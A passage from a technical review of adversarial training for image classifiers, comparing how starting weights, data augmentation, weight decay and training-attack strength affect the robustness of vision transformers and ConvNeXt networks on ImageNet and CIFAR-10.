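To settle the dispute, a comparison would have to give each optimiser the same search over learning rates and schedules, from the same starting weights. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) does roughly this for ordinary training, with an equal tuning budget for each optimiser and three fresh runs at the best setting, but it tests on naturally corrupted images rather than attacks. None of the three adversarial comparisons reports an equal search. For now, copying a complete recipe that has worked is safer than picking an optimiser by name. SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 and clipping has worked from ImageNet weights on small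 datasets, and AdamW with a learning rate of 0.0005, warmup and cosine decay has worked on ImageNet itself.

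## What weights should training start from, and how much data augmentation should it use?

Adversarial training can start from random weights, from weights produced by ordinary training on unaltered images (clean pre-training), or from weights produced by an earlier round of adversarial training. One group of researchers recommends limiting data augmentation, the random changes made to training images, to crops, flips and colour changes, while another recommends heavy augmentation from the first epoch. Much of this disagreement seems to come from their different starting weights.

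### Clean pre-training

Mo and colleagues trained ViT-B adversarially on CIFAR-10, starting either from random weights or from weights produced by ordinary training on ImageNet or ImageNet-21k, a collection of 14 million images in 21,000 classes. The network that started from random weights underfit, with a robust accuracy of only about 30% even on its training images. Pre-training raised robust accuracy on test images by about 16 points on average, though ImageNet-21k helped slightly less than ImageNet. The pattern was similar on Imagenette, where a benefit is less surprising because ImageNet contains all of Imagenette's classes.

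Mo and colleagues conclude that transformers need pre-training to fit the data in adversarial training. But their runs lasted 40 epochs by default, which is very short for a transformer that starts from random weights; DeiT's standard schedule for ordinary training is 300. The experiment shows that ViT-B cannot catch up without pre-training in a short run with SGD, but not whether it could with more time or another optimiser.

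Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, tested clean pre-training on the same ImageNet images that they later used for adversarial training, so the benefit could not come from extra data. Each run in the table lasted 50 epochs and used a two-step attack at 4/255. The Isotropic ConvNeXt keeps one grid size throughout, as a plain vision transformer does, but mixes information with convolutions instead of attention. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

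| Network | Random weights, crops only | Clean pre-training, crops only | Clean pre-training, heavy augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 64.0 / 37.1 | 69.4 / 41.6 | 71.0 / 46.5 |
| ConvNeXt-T with ConvStem | 64.2 / 37.6 | 69.1 / 42.2 | 69.1 / 47.5 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 60.5 / 31.7 | 68.0 / 38.9 | 64.5 / 38.5 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S with ConvStem | 62.1 / 33.5 | 69.5 / 41.8 | 69.5 / 42.1 |
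| ViT-S | 61.5 / 31.8 | 66.8 / 39.1 | 65.2 / 39.2 |
| ViT-S with ConvStem | 62.8 / 34.4 | 71.2 / 44.3 | 69.9 / 44.0 |

Pre-training raised clean and robust accuracy for every network. The two ConvNeXt-T networks gained about 4.5 points of robust accuracy and the other four gained at least 7. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the first stages of adversarial training being much easier for a network that already has a low loss on clean images, even though it has no robustness yet.

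The comparison favours pre-training in one respect, because the pre-trained networks had more training in total. By Singh and colleagues' method of counting compute, 50 epochs with a two-step attack take 150 forward and backward passes per image, since each epoch uses two for the attack and one for the weight update. Their ViT-S started from published DeiT-S weights, and DeiT's standard 300 epochs would add 300 passes. They report no run from random weights with a similar total.

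The closest comparison is the DeiT-S of Debenedetti and colleagues, which has the same architecture as ViT-S. It started from random weights, trained for 110 epochs with a one-step attack (220 passes) and reached 37.90% robust accuracy, about a point below the 39.1% of the pre-trained ViT-S. The two recipes differ in other ways, but much of the 7.3 points that ViT-S gained from pre-training probably came from making up for a short schedule. This matters little to anyone who can download the pre-trained weights, since they don't have to do the pre-training themselves.

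A larger pre-training dataset doesn't seem to help. When Singh and colleagues started from ImageNet-21k weights instead, ConvNeXt-T's robust accuracy rose by 0.2 points in a 50-epoch run and fell by 0.3 in a 300-epoch run, while ViT-B's fell by 0.4. Each difference is too small to be meaningful on its own. But Mo and colleagues reached the same conclusion with another optimiser and much smaller images, so this is one of the better-supported findings about starting weights.

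Pre-trained weights are useful even when they don't fit the whole network. No published weights existed for the networks with a ConvStem, so Singh and colleagues gave the stem random weights, copied the rest from the standard network and did up to 100 epochs of ordinary training before the adversarial training. Skipping the ordinary training lowered accuracy fairly little. For ViT-S with a ConvStem and heavy augmentation, robust accuracy fell from 44.0% to 43.3% and clean accuracy from 69.9% to 68.0%.

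### Starting from weights that are already robust

Debenedetti and colleagues tested adversarial pre-training with XCiT-S12 on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. They first trained the network adversarially on ImageNet at the same budget, then for 20 more epochs on CIFAR-10 with the TRADES loss and ten-step PGD. For comparison, they trained the same network on CIFAR-10 from random weights for 300 epochs, and again from random weights with added synthetic images.

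| Starting weights | Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | CIFAR-10 | 82.84% | 39.49% |
| Random | CIFAR-10 and synthetic images | 80.01% | 47.88% |
| Adversarial training on ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 90.06% | 56.14% |

Adversarial pre-training added nearly 17 points of robust accuracy and 7 points of clean accuracy. The synthetic images recovered about half of the robust accuracy but lowered clean accuracy.

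With random weights, XCiT-S12 probably failed because it overfitted the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 over 300 epochs, the opposite of the problem with Mo and colleagues' ViT-B. Extra images helped XCiT-S12, and they should not have helped much if it had been unable to fit the original ones. A transformer with random weights can therefore do badly on a small dataset by underfitting or overfitting, depending on how long it trains. XCiT-S12's learning rate may also have been wrong, because Debenedetti and colleagues chose it for networks with pre-trained weights.

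They did not include clean pre-training in this comparison, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from starting with robust weights. The closest result from clean ImageNet weights is 49.06%, for Mo and colleagues' ViT-B. That is seven points lower, but the run used a different architecture, loss and augmentation. The quality of the adversarial pre-training seems to matter less than whether it is done at all, since the baseline that used the canonical recipe with ε-warm-up finished less than two points lower, at 54.37%.

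Training at a large perturbation budget can also start from a network adversarially trained at a smaller one. Singh and colleagues took networks that they had trained on ImageNet at 4/255 and trained them for 25 more epochs at 8/255. ViT-S with a ConvStem reached 67.5% clean and 28.2% robust accuracy, compared with 63.5% and 25.0% for the XCiT-S12 that Debenedetti and colleagues had trained at 8/255 from the start. This is good evidence that raising the budget in stages takes little additional compute. It doesn't show that doing so produces a better network than training at 8/255 from the start, because the ViT already had about six points higher robust accuracy than the XCiT at 4/255.

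### Self-supervised and image-text weights

Many published vision models are now trained without class labels. DINO, for example, trains a network to give matching outputs for different crops of the same image. According to *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025), classifiers built on DINO are no more robust to adversarial examples than ordinary supervised ones, and some researchers therefore combine self-supervision with adversarial training. DINO weights could still be a good starting point, because ordinary supervised weights also have no robustness at the usual perturbation budgets, yet they help adversarial training a great deal.

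*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) ranks combinations of network, starting weights and loss by their results after fine-tuning. After five epochs, the three best combinations all used convolutional networks (ConvNeXt-T twice and ResNet-50 once) and started from robust supervised ImageNet weights. Such a short test favours weights that are already robust, because five epochs give a network little time to become robust.

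The starting weights made less difference among the large networks. ViT-B starting from ordinary supervised weights came first, with a ranking score of 1,502. ConvNeXt-B came next, scoring 1,499 from CLIP weights, which are learned by matching pictures with their captions, and 1,474 from robust weights. The CLIP result suggests that a network can do about as well starting from weights learned without class labels, but ConvNeXt-B is a convolutional network, so this may not hold for transformers.

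### What heavy augmentation does

Heavy augmentation usually combines four methods. MixUp blends two training images and their labels in the same proportion:

$$\tilde x=\lambda x_1+(1-\lambda)x_2,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_1+(1-\lambda)y_2.$$

With λ = 0.75, Mixup blends 75% of a cat picture with 25% of a dog picture and labels the result "75% cat, 25% dog". CutMix uses the same mixed label but pastes a rectangle from one image into the other. At λ = 0.75 the rectangle has half the height and half the width of the image, so it covers a quarter of the area. RandAugment randomly picks a few transformations, such as rotations and brightness changes, from a fixed list and applies them. Random Erasing blanks out a random rectangle or fills it with noise.

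In adversarial training, the attack is added after these changes. The image that is 75% cat is already partly dog, and the attacker may then push it further. Four groups, using quite different set-ups, have tried to find out how much augmentation a network can tolerate when it is also trained on attacks.

| Study | Starting weights | Training data | Optimiser and attack | Recommended augmentation |
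|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Random | ImageNet | AdamW, one step at 4/255 | RandAugment, MixUp and CutMix, with strength rising over ten epochs |
| Debenedetti and colleagues | Random | ImageNet | AdamW, one step at 4/255 | Crops, flips and colour changes only |
| Mo and colleagues | Clean pre-training | CIFAR-10, Imagenette | SGD, ten steps at 8/255 | MixUp and CutMix, without RandAugment |
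| Singh and colleagues | Clean pre-training | ImageNet | AdamW, two steps at 4/255 | All four methods from the first epoch |

### Augmentation from random weights

Bai and colleagues first trained DeiT-S with RandAugment, MixUp and CutMix at full strength, and it reached only about 4% robust accuracy under five-step PGD. They call this a collapse, although 4% is well above chance. They concluded that images both augmented and attacked were too hard to learn from, so they increased augmentation strength gradually over the first ten epochs, for example by raising RandAugment's magnitude from 1 to 9. DeiT-S then reached about 44% under the same attack and 35.50% under AutoAttack.

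Bai and colleagues also tried leaving out the heavy augmentation. Robust accuracy under 100 steps of PGD fell by 8.4 points to 31.9%, and clean accuracy fell by 6.6 points to 59.9%. These drops may not be due to augmentation alone, because the run also replaced AdamW with SGD and changed the learning-rate schedule. Bai and colleagues name the optimiser as a key factor in the result.

Debenedetti and colleagues kept AdamW and came to the opposite conclusion. They trained the small XCiT-N12 on ImageNet-100 with all sixteen combinations of the four methods, using light augmentation in every run. Robust accuracy under APGD-CE was 39.22% with light augmentation alone and 35.38% with all four methods added. Averaging the differences between the eight pairs of runs that differ only in one method gives an estimate of that method's effect.

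| Method | Robust accuracy when used alone | Average change over eight pairs |
|---|---|---|
| MixUp | 38.56% | +0.6 points |
| CutMix | 36.30% | −2.3 points |
| RandAugment | 37.64% | −2.3 points |
| Random Erasing | 39.22% | −0.5 points |

CutMix and RandAugment cause most of the loss in robust accuracy. MixUp's positive average effect is misleading, because it lowered robust accuracy in all four pairs without CutMix and raised it in all four pairs with CutMix. The gain with CutMix is probably a side effect of the timm library, which Debenedetti and colleagues used. When both methods are on, timm by default applies only one of them to each batch, so switching MixUp on halves the amount of CutMix. MixUp also lowered clean accuracy from 66.78% to 61.04% when it was the only heavy augmentation method.

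They then moved to the full ImageNet and changed the canonical recipe for XCiT-S12 one step at a time.

| Recipe for XCiT-S12 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical recipe | 71.68% | 28.70% |
| With ten epochs of ε-warm-up | 71.98% | 29.36% |
| With light augmentation as well | 71.70% | 38.78% |
| With weight decay of 0.5 as well | 72.34% | 41.78% |

Light augmentation accounts for 9.4 of the 13.1 points gained in robust accuracy, and clean accuracy barely changes. When Debenedetti and colleagues added Random Erasing back to the final recipe, robust accuracy fell to 40.60%, even though Random Erasing alone had done no harm on ImageNet-100.

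The gain is much smaller for other networks. The complete recipe raised DeiT-S from 32.70% to 37.90%, and light augmentation with ε-warm-up raised PoolFormer-M12 from 34.08% to 34.72%. The nine-point gain is therefore specific to XCiT, and a plain vision transformer should gain less. Still, the light recipe beat the canonical one in adversarial training for every network tested. In ordinary training, without attacks, the canonical recipe gave each of these networks between one and two points more clean accuracy than the light one.

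Debenedetti and colleagues also trained DeiT-S with AdamW and light augmentation and reached 37.90%, compared with the 35.50% Bai and colleagues got by raising the augmentation gradually. Weight decay and ε-warm-up differed too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of augmentation. But it shows that a plain transformer trained from random weights can do well without heavy augmentation, which Bai and colleagues' SGD run had made doubtful.

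### Augmentation after clean pre-training

Mo and colleagues added the augmentations to networks with clean ImageNet weights. On CIFAR-10, ViT-B became more robust with MixUp, CutMix or both, but less robust with RandAugment. Swin-B behaved similarly on Imagenette. The paper shows these results only as training curves, but we can roughly estimate the gain from its tables, because three networks appear both in an early table, apparently with simple augmentation, and in later ones with MixUp and CutMix added.

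| Network | CIFAR-10, simple | CIFAR-10, with MixUp and CutMix | Imagenette, simple | Imagenette, with MixUp and CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 48.33% | 49.06% | 64.20% | 67.00% |
| DeiT-S | 47.26% | 47.40% | 60.20% | 63.40% |
| Swin-B | 45.28% | 46.89% | 74.00% | 74.60% |

Robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose in all six cases, but by less than two points on CIFAR-10. The gains of about three points on Imagenette correspond to roughly 15 test images. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell for all three networks, by as much as 2.7 points for DeiT-S. On small datasets, the two mixing methods therefore seem to improve robustness somewhat after clean pre-training.

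Singh and colleagues used all four methods on ImageNet, and their results depend heavily on the architecture. Heavy augmentation added 4.9 points of robust accuracy to ConvNeXt-T and 5.3 to its version with a ConvStem. ViT-S gained only 0.1 points, and ViT-S with a ConvStem lost 0.3. Both ViTs also lost more than a point of clean accuracy. They kept heavy augmentation for the ViTs anyway, partly because it made them somewhat more robust to kinds of perturbation not used in training. They also found that networks with a single grid size need longer training before heavy augmentation helps.

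Part of ConvNeXt's gain arises because Singh and colleagues compared against a basic setting that uses only random crops. They also tested a middle setting, the light augmentation of Debenedetti and colleagues, which adds flips and colour changes.

| Augmentation, 50 epochs after clean pre-training | ViT-S with ConvStem, robust accuracy | ConvNeXt-T with ConvStem, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Crops only | 44.3% | 42.2% |
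| Crops, flips and colour changes | 43.6% | 45.3% |
| Heavy augmentation | 44.0% | 47.5% |

More than half of ConvNeXt's 5.3-point gain came from flips and colour changes, whose use is not disputed. Heavy augmentation added 2.2 points. For the ViT, the three augmentation settings are within a point of each other, so the choice makes little difference after clean pre-training in a run of this length.

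### Why the starting weights change the answer

The clearest evidence that starting weights and augmentation interact comes from ConvNeXt-T. Debenedetti and colleagues failed to train it from random weights with heavy augmentation, and Singh and colleagues failed to train a ConvNeXt the same way. After clean pre-training, the same augmentation made ConvNeXt-T more robust. The evidence for plain transformers is less direct. When trained from random weights, DeiT-S did about five points worse under the canonical recipe than under the light one, while augmentation made little difference to the pre-trained ViT-S. No study trained the same transformer from both kinds of weights with both levels of augmentation. Singh and colleagues came closest, and their table lacks only random weights with heavy augmentation.

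Pre-training may help because it splits a hard task into two easier ones. Nearly all of Singh and colleagues' pre-trained networks had already learned from heavily augmented images during ordinary training, so only the attack was new to them when adversarial training began. A network that starts from random weights has to learn to recognise objects, handle blended and distorted images, and resist attacks all at once. Raising the augmentation gradually, as Bai and colleagues did, has a similar effect within a single run.

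Network capacity probably matters too. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that adversarial training already uses much of a network's capacity, because the network has to classify every permitted version of each image correctly, and that heavy augmentation uses more without a matching benefit. A result from Rebuffi and colleagues, cited by Singh and colleagues, fits this explanation. They trained the much larger ViT-B for 300 epochs with heavy augmentation, apparently without clean pre-training, and reached 53.50% robust accuracy on ImageNet. The long schedule, with its slower learning-rate warm-up, may have helped as much as the network's size.

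Another possibility is that heavy augmentation weakens the attacks used in training. Debenedetti and colleagues measured this by comparing the loss L after a k-step attack with the loss after 200 steps of PGD:

$$d_k=\frac{L_k-L_{200}}{L_{200}}.$$

A value near zero means that the short attack is almost as strong as the long one, and a value of −0.5 means that it reaches only half the loss. By this measure, short attacks on XCiT-S12 were very weak under the canonical recipe with ε-warm-up but close to full strength under the light recipe. Training against weak attacks makes a network less robust at test time, which could explain why heavy augmentation harmed XCiT so much.

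Pre-training is a better explanation than the two-step attack for why Singh and colleagues could use heavy augmentation, at least for ConvNeXt. When they retrained ConvNeXt-T with a ConvStem using a one-step attack, training did not fail, and robust accuracy was 46.4%, compared with 47.5% for the two-step attack.

### Weight decay

Weight decay discourages large weights. Debenedetti and colleagues tried seven values with XCiT-N12 on ImageNet-100 after removing the heavy augmentation. The best value was 0.5, ten times the standard 0.05, which gave 42.02% robust accuracy. The other six gave between 38.66% and 40.88%. On the full ImageNet, the same increase added 3.0 points for XCiT-S12. They suspect the larger value helps by replacing some of the regularisation that heavy augmentation had provided.

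Singh and colleagues write that varying weight decay around their default of 0.05 has no impact on robustness, but their results support this only for values below 0.05. They measured robust accuracy after clean pre-training and with heavy augmentation.

| Weight decay | ViT-S with ConvStem | ConvNeXt-T with ConvStem |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 44.0% | 47.2% |
| 0.05 | 44.0% | 47.5% |
| 0.5 | 37.2% | 27.5% |

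A weight decay of 0.5, the value that worked best for Debenedetti and colleagues, lowered ConvNeXt-T's score by 20 points here. The architecture alone can't explain the drop, since they reached 44.44% with a standard ConvNeXt-T and the same weight decay. They started from random weights and used light augmentation, and either difference could be responsible. If large weight decay is a substitute for heavy augmentation, using both may regularize the model too much.

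Another possible explanation is the starting weights. AdamW multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ here is the weight decay. Singh and colleagues' 50-epoch runs had roughly 46,000 steps with an average learning rate of about 0.0005. Over a full run, decay alone would shrink the starting weights to about a third of their size at λ = 0.05, and to about a hundred-thousandth at λ = 0.5. The larger value would therefore erase nearly everything the network learned in pre-training, except what the gradients rebuilt. A network that starts from random weights has no pre-training to lose. A run with clean pre-training, light augmentation and a weight decay of 0.5 would help distinguish the two explanations, but neither group reports one.

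### Choosing settings for each starting point

Training on ImageNet that has to start from random weights should use light augmentation, AdamW with a weight decay of 0.5, and ε-warm-up. The weight decay is the main risk. PoolFormer-M12 needed 0.05, so if a run collapses at 0.5, it is worth trying 0.05 before changing anything else. On a dataset as small as CIFAR-10, random weights are a poor choice without a very large supply of synthetic images.

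When training on ImageNet starts from clean pre-trained weights, weight decay should stay at 0.05 or below. A ConvNeXt should get heavy augmentation from the first epoch. For a plain vision transformer trained for about 50 epochs, crops alone work as well as heavy augmentation and keep clean accuracy slightly higher. On CIFAR-10 and similar datasets, MixUp and CutMix are worth trying, but RandAugment is best left out. ImageNet weights are enough in either case, so ImageNet-21k weights are unnecessary.

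If robust ImageNet weights exist for the architecture, they are probably the best start for a smaller dataset. Debenedetti and colleagues and Singh and colleagues both fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs with a peak learning rate of 0.0002. Debenedetti and colleagues lightened their augmentation further, dropping the colour changes and narrowing the range of random crops and rescaling, because a 32-pixel image contains little detail. Singh and colleagues used RandAugment. XCiT-S12 reached 56.14% robust accuracy with the lighter augmentation, and ConvNeXt-T with a ConvStem reached 55.97% with RandAugment. This is only weak evidence because the networks differ, but it suggests that either augmentation can work when the starting network is already robust.

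## How strong must the attacks be in training and in testing, and what do they cost?

An attack of K steps needs K gradients with respect to the image, each requiring a forward and a backward pass through the network. The weight update requires one more forward and backward pass. Ordinary training needs only the update, so adversarial training takes about K + 1 times as much computation, or twice as much with FGSM, three times with a two-step attack and eleven times with a ten-step attack. The true ratio is somewhat lower because an attack doesn't need gradients for the weights.

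Ten-step attacks are practical on CIFAR-10, even though they require eleven passes per image instead of one. Mo and colleagues used them on 50,000 images for 40 epochs, or 22 million passes. ImageNet has 1.28 million training images, and Debenedetti and colleagues trained on them for 110 epochs with a one-step attack, or about 280 million passes. Ten steps would have taken 1.5 billion. Their XCiT-S12 took 19.5 hours to train on 64 Google TPU cores, so a ten-step version would take about four and a half days. They also trained 32 networks on ImageNet-100 to choose the recipe. Because of the computation required, most ImageNet runs use one to three steps.

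### Catastrophic overfitting

Training with one-step attacks can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under multi-step attacks falls to nearly zero, often within a single epoch, while accuracy under FGSM rises sharply and sometimes exceeds clean accuracy. The network can still tell clean images apart, unlike in the collapse to chance accuracy that exploding gradients cause. Catastrophic overfitting also differs from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy declines gradually, as *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) notes.

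Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, trace the failure to the fixed size of the FGSM step. If every training attack moves the image by the full ε, the network can lower its loss by learning to handle changes of that size while neglecting smaller ones. One of their networks, trained at 8/255, stayed accurate under FGSM at 6/255 but failed at 2/255. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the attack budget, because a larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that an early sign of the failure is a few attacked images having a lower loss than before the attack. Penalising these cases during training prevented the failure in its experiments.

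The evidence on transformers is mixed. Teymourian and colleagues trained ViT-Small on CIFAR-10 and on PathMNIST, a set of microscope images of tissue. Their one-step method, SORA, varies the step size.

| Dataset | Training attack | Clean | FGSM | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 38.04% | 25.41% | 25.39% | 21.91% |
| CIFAR-10 | SORA | 37.48% | 25.23% | 25.16% | 21.71% |
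| CIFAR-10 | PGD, two steps | 45.70% | 26.82% | 26.52% | 22.21% |
| PathMNIST | FGSM | 56.96% | 82.40% | 8.15% | 8.02% |
| PathMNIST | SORA | 76.70% | 51.96% | 34.25% | 25.74% |
| PathMNIST | PGD, two steps | 74.28% | 49.89% | 46.94% | 43.09% |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy was the same under FGSM and PGD-10 attacks, so there was no catastrophic overfitting. Teymourian and colleagues take this as support for the hypothesis that transformers are less prone to it than convolutional networks. But the network reached only 38% clean accuracy, so it may not have fitted the data well enough to overfit the attack. The same architecture failed badly on PathMNIST.

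SORA relies on two gradients that one-step training computes anyway. One is the gradient at the random starting point x′, which gives the attack its direction. The other is the gradient at the attacked image x′ + δ, which becomes available during the weight update. Their cosine similarity is

$$\mathrm{PertAlign}=\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x'),\ \nabla_x L(x'+\delta)\big).$$

If the loss is almost linear within the budget, both gradients point the same way and the value is close to 1. In one of the paper's runs, the value began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. SORA uses a closely related quantity to set a maximum step size, which shrinks as the loss becomes more curved. It then draws a random step below that maximum for every pixel value. On PathMNIST this restored much of ViT-Small's robustness, but the two-step attack, with 50% more passes, gave 17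 points more. For a transformer, a second step looks like the better protection if the computing time is available.

Large transformers also have trouble with one-step attacks on ImageNet. In *Towards Efficient Adversarial Training on Vision Transformers*, Wu, Gu and colleagues (2022), a different group from the one behind the Lion experiments, trained nineteen transformers from five families using FGSM with a random start. In three of the families, larger models were not reliably more robust. The 17-million-weight version of CaiT, a deeper variant of the plain transformer, reached 55.41% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD at 2/255, while the 68-million-weight version reached 52.76%. When they repeated one baseline run three times, training was unstable and accuracy occasionally dropped to zero, which they call catastrophic overfitting. But on ImageNet a full collapse also ends near zero, so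 the two failures can't be distinguished from the robust-accuracy curves alone. Swin-B, which uses windowed attention, trained steadily.

### How close short attacks come to the maximum

A short attack can be too weak even without such a dramatic failure. Debenedetti and colleagues' measure of attack effectiveness, d_k, shows this by comparing the loss after k steps with the loss after 200. If the loss were exactly linear within the budget, one FGSM step would find the maximum and d₁ would be zero. The measure therefore reflects much the same curvature as PertAlign.

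Debenedetti and colleagues first checked that 200 attack steps were enough by running attacks of up to 500 steps from twenty random starts on each of 32 images. The loss levelled off from about 100 steps, at nearly the same value for every start. They then attacked the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with 1, 2, 5 and 10 steps at intervals throughout training. With the light recipe, one-step attacks came closer to the 200-step loss on XCiT-S12 and ConvNeXt than on ResNet-50, and further steps added little. Short attacks fell furthest short of the 200-step loss on the XCiT-S12 trained with heavy augmentation.

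Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that the stronger training attacks made the first two networks more robust. This is plausible, but the networks' robustness could also have made the attacks stronger. Adversarial training tends to make the loss more linear around each image, so a network that has become robust for any reason will also be easier to attack in one step. Augmentation and weight decay also differed between the two XCiT recipes, and either could affect robustness directly. A better test, which the paper does not report, would be to train XCiT-S12 with heavy augmentation against ten-step attacks. If weak attacks caused its low robust accuracy of 29.36%, most of the gap to the light recipe should close.

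The comparison with ResNet-50 is also weaker because Debenedetti and colleagues measured d_k with the networks in training mode, due to a software bug and a limited computing budget. Training mode changes how batch normalisation works, and ResNet-50 has batch normalisation throughout, XCiT only in some layers, and ConvNeXt not at all. The comparison between the two XCiT recipes is safer because the architecture is the same.

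### XCiT-L12

XCiT-L12, a network with 104 million weights, provides better evidence that the training attack itself matters, because Debenedetti and colleagues trained it with one attack step and then with two. XCiT-M12 has 46 million weights. All figures are for attacks of size 4/255 on the same 5,000 ImageNet images.

| Network | Steps in training | PGD-10 | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
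| XCiT-M12 | 1 | 51.50% | 47.58% | 45.24% |
| XCiT-L12 | 1 | 52.22% | 46.14% | 43.78% |
| XCiT-L12 | 2 | not given | not given | 47.60% |

After one-step adversarial training, XCiT-L12 was slightly more accurate than the smaller XCiT-M12 under PGD-10 but clearly less accurate under the stronger attacks. Switching from PGD-10 to APGD-CE lowered XCiT-M12's accuracy by 3.9 points and XCiT-L12's by 6.1. The larger network had probably adapted partly to the weak training attack, which would be a mild form of catastrophic overfitting. Adding a second attack step during training raised its robust accuracy by 3.8 points.

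This is more than Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-T gained from a second step (1.1 points), and it fits the trouble Wu and colleagues had with their largest transformers. One-step attacks seem to become riskier as the network or the perturbation budget grows. At 8/255, even the small XCiT-S12 needed two steps, because with one step Debenedetti and colleagues saw strong label leaking, in which the network learns to infer the correct class from the pattern of the perturbation. They report no two-step run of XCiT-M12 at 4/255, so part of XCiT-L12's final 2.4-point lead at that budget may come from the second attack step rather than the network's size.

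### Dropping patches to save computation

Another way to lower the cost is to make each pass cheaper, and Wu and colleagues do this by discarding patches partway through the network. Attention works with any number of tokens, so the weights can stay as they are. For p tokens of width d, one transformer block needs roughly

$$12\,p\,d^2+2\,p^2d$$

multiplications. The second term is the quadratic cost for which attention is known, but in ViT-B, with p = 197 and d = 768, it makes up only about 4% of the total. The cost is therefore almost proportional to the number of tokens. Training on lower-resolution images saves computation in the same way.

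Dropping random patches before the first block saves time but makes the network much less robust. Wu and colleagues' method, attention-guided adversarial training, chooses the patches by how much the other tokens use them. If A_ij is the weight that token i gives to token j, averaged over the attention heads, the score of token j is

$$a_j=\sum_i A_{ij}.$$

Each block keeps the class token and the highest-scoring patches and discards the rest. ViT-B keeps 90% at each of its twelve blocks, so the last block processes 0.9¹¹, or about 31%, of the original tokens, and the average block about 60%. The discarded patches are mostly background and contribute little to the output, so the attack's gradient should still be nearly correct. In testing, the network uses all patches.

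The table shows results at 4/255, with robust accuracy under 100 steps of PGD. Each run lasted 300 epochs on eight A100 graphics processors.

| Network | Patches dropped | Training time | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | None | 20 hours | 64.03% | 31.20% |
| ViT-Tiny | At random | 13 hours | 58.10% | 27.25% |
| ViT-Tiny | By attention | 13 hours | 63.02% | 31.04% |
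| ViT-Small | None | 47 hours | 66.92% | 33.82% |
| ViT-Small | At random | 33 hours | 60.18% | 28.91% |
| ViT-Small | By attention | 32 hours | 66.10% | 33.40% |
| ViT-Base | None | 86 hours | 65.18% | 33.39% |
| ViT-Base | At random | 55 hours | 61.16% | 30.01% |
| ViT-Base | By attention | 56 hours | 67.93% | 34.78% |

Attention-guided dropping cut training time by about a third and left robust accuracy almost unchanged. The two APGD attacks, run separately, lowered the ViT-Base figures by less than a point, so the result doesn't depend on testing with PGD. But when Wu and colleagues removed 60% of the computation instead of 40%, ViT-Tiny's accuracy fell to 28.13%.

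ViT-Base even improved, perhaps because dropping patches also made one-step training more stable. Dropping patches at random also stabilized training, as did dropout on the attention output, which saves no computation. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper gives both 50.06% and 49.26% for what appears to be the same ViT-Base baseline at 2/255.

A good recipe can save more training compute than this method does. Wu and colleagues trained ViT-Small for 300 epochs with the usual DeiT and Swin settings and got 33.82% accuracy under PGD. Debenedetti and colleagues' light recipe gave the same architecture 37.90% under the stronger AutoAttack after 110 epochs. The recipe and the method could probably be combined, though neither paper tries it.

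### Checking for misleading gradients

When a test attack overstates robustness, gradient masking is usually the suspected cause. Adversarial examples exist within the budget, but the gradients don't lead the attack to them. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes an extreme case in which some convolutional networks trained on voting data were so confident that their gradients rounded to zero. In the same paper, the accuracy of another network under APGD did not change steadily as ε grew. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review with its own testing tool, Li and colleagues found that TRADES, a familiar training method, can also mask gradients at certain batch sizes, learning rates and values of β.

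A simple way to check an attack is to raise ε and see whether accuracy falls steadily to zero. An attacker with a large enough budget can turn any image into any other, so accuracy that stays high means the attack is failing. Debenedetti and colleagues ran AutoAttack on an XCiT-S12 they had trained at 4/255, and accuracy fell smoothly to about 0% at 16/255. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) includes a similar check in its main results, which test every network at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

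Another check is to run a black-box attack where the gradient-based ones failed, since its success would point to a problem with the gradients. In Debenedetti and colleagues' test on 5,000 images, the network still classified 2,345 correctly after both APGD attacks. FAB then fooled it on one more, and Square Attack, which is black-box, on none. This is reassuring, but the count doesn't match the rest of the paper. The remaining 2,344 images are 46.88% of the total, while the reported robust accuracy of XCiT-S12 is 41.78%. The figures may come from a different version of the network.

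Square Attack is weak, so the black-box check can only detect severe masking. On Wu and colleagues' ordinary ViT-Base at 4/255, Square Attack left 40.81% of images correctly classified, compared with 33.10% for APGD with the DLR loss. If masking caused the gradient-based attacks to miss a few percent of the images that are vulnerable, Square Attack could easily miss them too.

A checklist by Carlini and colleagues, summarised in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), also asks for proof that attacks have converged. People often run PGD with more and more steps and look for the accuracy to level off, but this can mislead. XCiT-S12's accuracy fell only from 49.16% with five steps to 48.69% with 100, yet AutoAttack brought it down to 41.78%. (The paper labels this PGD test 8/255, but the figures match its results for 4/255.)

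The step size probably explains part of the difference. Debenedetti and colleagues set it to 1.5ε divided by the number of steps, so a pixel value could move no more than 1.5ε in total, regardless of the number of steps. A value at one edge of its allowed range could therefore never reach the other edge, 2ε away, and adding steps only made the attack follow nearly the same path in smaller increments. APGD-CE starts with steps of 2ε, and Debenedetti and colleagues ran it from five random starts. The 200-step attack behind d_k may also have missed the true maximum, since its step size shrank with the number of steps too. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) likewise warns that measured robustness is very sensitive to attack settings and implementation details.

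### Attacks designed for attention

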